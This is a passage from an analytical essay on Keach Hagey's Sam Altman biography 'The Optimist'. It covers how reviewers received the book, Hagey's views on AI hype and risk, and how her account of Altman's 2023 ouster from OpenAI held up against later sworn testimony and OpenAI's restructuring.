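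OpenAI did not cooperate with Hao's book, although Hao said the company had promised for months that it would. Shortly before publication, Altman posted on X that OpenAI had participated in only two of the coming books, Hagey's and one by Ashlee Vance. He wrote that no book would get everything right, but that these two authors were trying to. Hao told Big Think that she took the post as an indirect reference to her book, and that OpenAI had not otherwise responded to the book. An endorsement like Altman's can hurt a biographer as well as help, and The Economist later called *The Optimist* "what could be called the authorised version". That is a little unfair to Hagey, because Altman had opposed the book and agreed to cooperate only after a long negotiation.

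Hashim, who read both books, found that Hao's corroborated virtually everything in Hagey's account and often expanded on it. This is fairly strong evidence that Altman's cooperation did little to distort Hagey's facts, though it isn't conclusive, since the two reporters probably spoke to some of the same people. The books differ much more in their conclusions. Hao thinks that OpenAI has betrayed its mission and compares AI companies to colonial empires, which The Economist and Hashim both thought went too far. Hashim thought Hagey's book was better, though he found Hao's more damning.

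Altman has also cooperated with writers who were harder on him. In 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a New Yorker investigation of more than 16,000 words into whether he can be trusted. He gave them numerous interviews, according to Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026). Access does not have to make a writer gentle, so where Hagey is gentle, that seems to reflect mostly her own judgment of him.

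### What the reviewers thought

Most reviews were good. Kirkus Reviews called the book "an exemplary blend of biography, financial technology reportage, and futurology", and Publishers Weekly praised its "crackerjack reporting". Book Marks' digest of reviews, *The Optimist*, classes those by Tim Wu in The New York Times and James Ball in The Guardian as raves. Wu called the book "excellent and deeply reported", while Ball thought Altman remained "the great enigma at its core". *We finally know why Sam Altman was fired from OpenAI*, in Casey Newton's newsletter Platformer, described the book's account of the firing as "the most thorough explanation to date". Farrow, who had reported on the same events, said in the 2026 interview *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth* that Hagey had "done great work", though in his view no definitive account existed before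 his own.

Reviewers disagreed about whether the book is for or against Altman. In a 2025 newsletter for The Information, Abram Brown sorted recent books about Altman by how skeptical they were and put Hagey's among those that "view him pretty positively". Hashim called it a "damning assessment". Kirkus Reviews found Altman far worthier of attention than most tech giants. The most likely reason for the disagreement is that Hagey reports damaging things in a mild tone and lets readers judge Altman for themselves.

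Brown also noticed that Hao's was the only one of these books to reach the Times bestseller list, and took this as a possible sign that people outside Silicon Valley share her pessimism. Brown may be right, but a book can sell for many other reasons.

The least impressed reviewer was Haggstrom (2025), a Swedish mathematician who writes about the dangers of AI. In *On Sam Altman*, he called the book boring and a disappointment. He had wanted some sense of Altman's inner life, but found him "an opaque and distant character throughout". He was unsure whether to blame Altman or the book, but leaned toward the book because the supporting characters seemed just as distant. He was particularly tired of their one-page biographies, which began with a birthplace and the parents' jobs and rarely led anywhere. Those biographies do make the book less of a one-man story. He also learned very little about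 how Altman sees the risk that AI could destroy humanity.

### Hagey on AI and its risks

In interviews about the book, Hagey has called AI a "moral project", and OpenAI's history helps explain why. Its founders presented it as a way to protect the world from a dangerous technology by building that technology first and more carefully, not as a way to make money. People who believe this about their work tend to treat a disagreement over a product launch as a question of right and wrong.

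Hagey was skeptical at first about AI's economic power, but became less so after using it herself. That is a sensible way for a reporter to form a view, though her experience is better evidence of the tools' usefulness to a writer than of their effect on the whole economy. She had also expected OpenAI to make business products for Microsoft to sell, and told TWiT that its success with consumers was something "I didn't see coming".

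She is less convinced by the industry's vocabulary. Altman once defined AI safety to her as, roughly, a world that is better with AI than without it. By that definition, a technology could cause several disasters and still count as safe if its benefits were large enough. OpenAI exists to build artificial general intelligence, or human-level AI, but she said that the term's meaning "moves" and that the company increasingly admits this.

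Her most debatable view is that the people who fear AI and the people who promote it belong to one "hype universe". Both groups expect AI to be immensely powerful, and a warning that a product could end the world also makes the product sound important. The best evidence in her book comes from Loopt, an app that tracked its users' locations. When people worried about the tracking, Hagey writes, Altman "played up these fears to pitch Loopt as particularly safety-conscious". He then went to Washington and suggested that lawmakers could regulate the industry with Loopt's help. Hashim found this strikingly similar to OpenAI's lobbying.

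But a risk can be real even when the person warning about it profits from the warning. At Loopt, Altman had a commercial reason to talk about the dangers of location tracking, and those dangers were real, because someone who can see where a phone is can follow its owner home. A speaker's motive is a reason to check a warning more carefully, but the check has to examine the technology, such as what AI systems can do and how well their developers can control them. The people giving the warnings also don't all have the same motive. Yudkowsky has no AI product to sell and wants the companies to stop building AI.

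Altman's behavior does not fit the theory very well either. Haggstrom points out that Altman used to speak freely about catastrophe. In 2023 he talked about "lights out for all of us" and signed a public statement on the risk of extinction. After the ouster that November he went quiet on the subject, while OpenAI was raising more money than ever. If talk of doom were mainly good advertising, this would have been an odd time to give it up. Haggstrom wonders whether Altman had seen new evidence that AI was safe or had only realized that such talk might be bad for business, and complains that he found no answer in the biography.

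## Unnamed sources, sworn testimony and the 2023 ouster of Altman

The OpenAI board that fired Altman on 17 November 2023 had six members, including Altman. It ran the nonprofit that governed the company selling ChatGPT. OpenAI's investors had no vote in choosing the directors, whose duty was to the nonprofit's mission of making sure that advanced AI benefits humanity. Four directors could dismiss the chief executive without owning any shares, whereas Redstone had controlled Viacom through four fifths of its votes.

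### What the Journal reported during the crisis

The directors announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and explained little else, so reporters depended on people who would talk privately. Hagey and her colleagues at the Journal covered the crisis as it unfolded. They reported that Helen Toner, a director who studied AI safety at Georgetown University, had told OpenAI's executives that the company's collapse could be "consistent with the mission".

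The remark made the board look reckless, and executives who wanted Altman back had a reason to repeat it. It also fairly described nonprofit control, since a board whose duty is to humanity could in principle decide that humanity would be better off without the company. Toner's fellow director Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, later testified that he thought this was not true of OpenAI in November 2023.

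### The account of March 2025

Hagey's much fuller version appeared in the Journal on 28 March 2025, in an excerpt from *The Optimist* headlined "The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI". The excerpt drew on dozens of interviews with insiders, according to *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*, Al-Sibai's retelling on the technology site Futurism.

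The excerpt opens shortly before the firing, at a private dinner in Los Angeles where Peter Thiel warned Altman about effective altruism. The movement tries to work out how to do the most good and has taken a strong interest in the dangers of AI. The Decoder quotes Thiel as telling Altman that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "programmed half the people in your company to believe in that stuff".

Hagey then describes what the directors had been finding out. *OpenAI #12*, a newsletter post by Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who is very critical of Altman, lists the main claims. Altman had not told the board about ChatGPT before its release. He said that a joint safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner found that it had approved only one. He had let Microsoft test GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval, and the directors did not hear of it from him. In the summer of 2023,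 one director learned by chance of a problem with OpenAI's startup fund, and it took the board months to discover that Altman owned the fund.

Sutskever then called Toner, which he rarely did, and suggested that she speak to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Murati said that Altman had brought a human resources representative to their one-on-one meetings for weeks, until she promised to keep certain information from the board. She also complained that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, reported to her but bypassed her and went to Altman whenever they disagreed.

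Sutskever also had grievances against Altman, who had promised both him and another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, that they could direct the company's research. Altman had also told him that a fourth director, Tasha McCauley, thought Toner should leave the board because of an article Toner had written. According to Hagey, McCauley had said no such thing. Mowshowitz thinks this lie alone justified the firing. Sutskever and Murati sent the directors their evidence as long PDFs in emails set to disappear.

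On a video call on 16 November, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, voted to fire Altman and remove Brockman from the board. Trust was so low by then that the others had wondered whether Sutskever was a spy sent to test their loyalty, and they told him so. They asked Murati to take over as chief executive but did not tell her why they had fired Altman. According to Mowshowitz, the board kept quiet largely to protect Murati, who had supplied much of its evidence. Staff began to see the firing as a coup, Murati turned against the board, and Altman returned within days.

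Hagey names nearly everyone in this story, which can make it look more openly sourced than it is. A named character is not necessarily a named source. The evidence behind the story is of several kinds:

- Documents. The firmest part is the set of screenshots that Murati supplied, including Slack messages, because other people could later read them.
- People on the record. Toner had said publicly in May 2024 that "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter", as Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, reported for Fortune. Altman gave Hagey interviews for the book and is an obvious possible source for the dinner with Thiel, though even he could only have supplied his memory of Thiel's words.
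- Unnamed insiders. The private calls, the suspicion that Sutskever was a spy and everything about what people were thinking rest mainly on them.

### Sutskever and Exhibit 20

Musk sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. Lawyers for Musk and OpenAI questioned Sutskever under oath on 1 October 2025, and Hagey's article was Exhibit 20. According to *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever did not recognize the article when Musk's lawyer first showed it to him. Later Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, read him sentences from it and asked whether they were true. Very few reporters have their work checked under oath by the person whose thoughts they described.

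Hagey had written that Sutskever was waiting for a moment when "the board dynamics" would allow the directors to replace Altman. Sutskever confirmed this, saying he had been waiting for a time when "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam". He had considered removing Altman for at least a year but would not call it planning, because removing him was not feasible until several directors left.

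The vote count supports his argument. Mowshowitz counts nine directors before those departures, five of them loyal to Altman, so the other four could not have outvoted them. After three of the loyal directors left and nobody replaced them, the same four held a majority on a board of six.

Sutskever disputed part of the second sentence. Hagey had written that the staff's anger astounded him because he "had expected the employees of OpenAI to cheer". He said he "had not expected them to cheer" or "to feel strongly either way". The correction is modest, since he badly misjudged the staff in both versions. He also said he had not spoken to Hagey for the article and did not know who had. So someone else had told her what he was thinking, and that person was right about his strategy but wrong about how he expected the staff to react.

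OpenAI did not dispute either sentence at the deposition. Eddy seemed more interested in showing that the board had acted badly. Sutskever agreed that the process was rushed and put this down to the directors' inexperience "in board matters".

Eddy also asked about Toner's remark, and here Sutskever confirmed the Journal's 2023 reporting. He said she made it at a meeting between the directors and the executive team, after the executives argued that OpenAI would fall apart without Altman and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. Toner answered that OpenAI's collapse would be consistent with it, and Sutskever thought she had put it "even more directly than that". In context, the remark sounds more like a blunt reply to an argument Toner thought was bad than a plan to wreck the company.

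### Did Altman lie about the safety review?

One of the more serious claims in the excerpt is that Altman told Murati the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo, a version of OpenAI's main model, did not need to go through the safety board. When she checked, OpenAI's top lawyer said he had never told Altman that.

Sutskever had relied on Murati's word when he included this episode in his 52-page memo to the directors. At his deposition, he said he had not spoken to the lawyer, Jason Kwon, and did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He said he had thought he knew whether Altman wanted it reviewed, but realized "in hindsight" that he did not know.

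Murati's own testimony is therefore better evidence. In a recorded deposition that the court heard in May 2026, she said that Altman had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board, as Futurism reported. She was the person he had told. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her broader complaint, which was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". (Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* has her accusing Musk, not Altman, of creating chaos, which looks like a slip.)

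A first-hand witness has now confirmed under oath that Altman told her something false about the review. Whether he meant to deceive her remains disputed. Altman could have misunderstood Kwon, or heard what he wanted to hear. In *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*, Farrow says that Altman no longer denies a pattern, and that Altman attributes it to a wish to please people and a dislike of conflict, accepts that it caused trouble earlier in his career, and says he has at least partly moved past it. These motives may explain why he would tell two researchers that each could run research. They less clearly explain why he would misreport a lawyer's advice, though he may have wanted to please colleagues who were in a hurry to release a product.

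### The motive for the firing

Hagey concluded that the directors removed Altman because they no longer believed what he told them, not because they feared AI, as many people assumed after the ouster. Mowshowitz agrees, but complains that by opening with Thiel's warning she may have left hasty readers thinking that fear of AI was the reason. That is a reasonable criticism of how she ordered the story, but not of her facts.

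Toner's testimony supports Hagey. In a video shown at the trial, she said there was "no one single cause" but "a pattern of behavior" related to Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight (Fortune, 2026). Sutskever gave the court a similar account. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he spent about a year collecting evidence of Altman's "consistent pattern of lying". In his earlier deposition, however, he said that he had considered removing Altman for a year and had gathered the supporting screenshots only after directors asked for them.

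OpenAI's lawyer pointed toward another explanation when she asked Sutskever about Toner's past connection to Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and its links to the rival company Anthropic. Sutskever then said that on the weekend after the firing, the board discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He was "very unhappy" about it and recalled that the other directors were more supportive, Toner most of all. The talks ended almost at once because of practical obstacles. If his memory is right, some directors were willing to hand OpenAI to a company known for its concern with safety, but this is weak evidence of why they fired Altman, because they discussed the merger after the firing.

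Witnesses under oath still forget things and have their own interests. Sutskever said he could not remember many details. He also still owned a stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers, so he had some financial reason to go easy on Altman, which gives his criticism of Altman more weight. Murati runs a competing AI company, Thinking Machines Lab, which might give her a reason to be harsher on him. Yet she testified that she had supported Altman's return because she feared the company would become unstable without him, according to The Free Press Journal.

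### How many witnesses were there?

The deposition showed that Sutskever's memo relied on second-hand claims he had not checked, which readers of the excerpt could hardly have known. He said that most or perhaps all of the screenshots in it came from Murati. The memo's claim that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behavior also came from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He also did not check with several other people named in the memo, because "it didn't occur to me". He told Eddy that he had since learned to treat second-hand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation".

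Suppose a reporter interviews the three board members who read Sutskever's memo and a lawyer who has seen it, and all four say that Altman lost his job at Y Combinator for creating chaos. If all four learned this from the memo, the reporter has only one source, which relies on what Lightcap supposedly told Murati. Hagey's dozens of interviews protect against this problem only where her interviewees had seen different things. She had done her own reporting on Y Combinator for the book, so she did not depend on the memo there. Much more depended on Murati for the complaints inside OpenAI in 2023.

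Farrow and Marantz's New Yorker investigation of April 2026 broadened the evidence by drawing on memos by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic well before Murati complained to the board. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the investigation's description of the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Amodei competes with Altman, but not all of his complaints came through Murati.

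Farrow praised Hagey's work but told The Verge that "there really wasn't a definitive understanding of the actual alleged proof points." This criticism is narrow. Hagey had published the sequence of events and many of the allegations a year earlier, and the parts that later witnesses addressed have mostly held up. But the public didn't have enough of the underlying evidence to judge the allegations for itself.

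OpenAI bears some of the responsibility for that. The directors who had fired Altman insisted on an outside investigation when they left, and the law firm WilmerHale carried it out. Farrow reports that the firm delivered its findings only orally. The public got a press release of about 800 words that attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust. Altman told Farrow he believed everyone who later joined the board had received the briefing. A person with direct knowledge called this a lie, though Farrow allowed that Altman might have been misinformed.

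### Power on paper and in practice

Hagey concludes from the ouster that investors and staff hold the power at OpenAI, regardless of who has legal control. The directors had the authority to fire Altman, but the staff's threat to leave and pressure from investors forced them to take him back. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal Slack messages to show a more recent case that fits her conclusion, in which staff prevailed over one of the company's most senior people.

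"Whatever the papers say" overstates the point a little, because the papers allowed four people to remove Altman in the first place. They also allowed the attorneys general of California and Delaware to object when OpenAI wanted to restructure. Musk evidently thought control was worth having. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that Musk had wanted it for himself and then for his children.

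In May 2025 OpenAI said its nonprofit would stay in charge after the restructuring. The next month Hagey predicted that nonprofit control would make it harder for the company to raise money. Investors have reason to hesitate before putting in billions if a board with no duty to maximize profit can delay a product or fire the person who persuaded them to invest.

OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also consider a stated public purpose. By April 2026 The Verge was describing OpenAI as an "almost trillion-dollar private company". That valuation reflects what investors are willing to pay, so the prediction looks wrong so far. OpenAI might have raised even more, or on better terms, without the nonprofit, but there is little sign of investors staying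 away.

Perhaps they did not expect the nonprofit to get in their way. *OpenAI Report Card*, a page by critics of the company, points out that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the business they are supposed to control. OpenAI's agreement with California required it to add one director who served only the nonprofit. It appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. The critics conclude that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but missed their intent. They are hardly neutral, but the same overlap could reassure an investor.

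Hagey's conclusion is also hard to reconcile with her prediction. If investors and staff hold the real power, nonprofit control should not frighten investors very much, and the fundraising since 2025 fits the conclusion better than the prediction. But *OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay* (Curry, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI had ruled out a stock market listing in 2026 over concerns about AI safety. A delay like this can cost investors money for the sake of the mission. It would support Hagey's prediction if the Foundation had forced the decision on an unwilling management, but the stated reason does not establish that.

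### Hagey's coverage since the book

Hagey has kept reporting on OpenAI for the Journal. In October 2025 she covered the company's promise to stay in California. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was then deciding whether to object to the restructuring, so OpenAI had good reason to reassure him.

In May 2026, during the trial, Hagey published a profile of Brockman, who was a defendant and a witness. Musk was asking the court to remove both Brockman and Altman from their posts. Brockman and Altman were also the two people who had lost board seats in the vote of 16 November 2023, and Sutskever had written a separate memo criticizing Brockman.

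Hagey's formal beat appears to have changed less than what she writes about. As of March 2026, Wikipedia described her as a media reporter at the Journal who covers dealings between technology companies and the media, and who "has also covered OpenAI".
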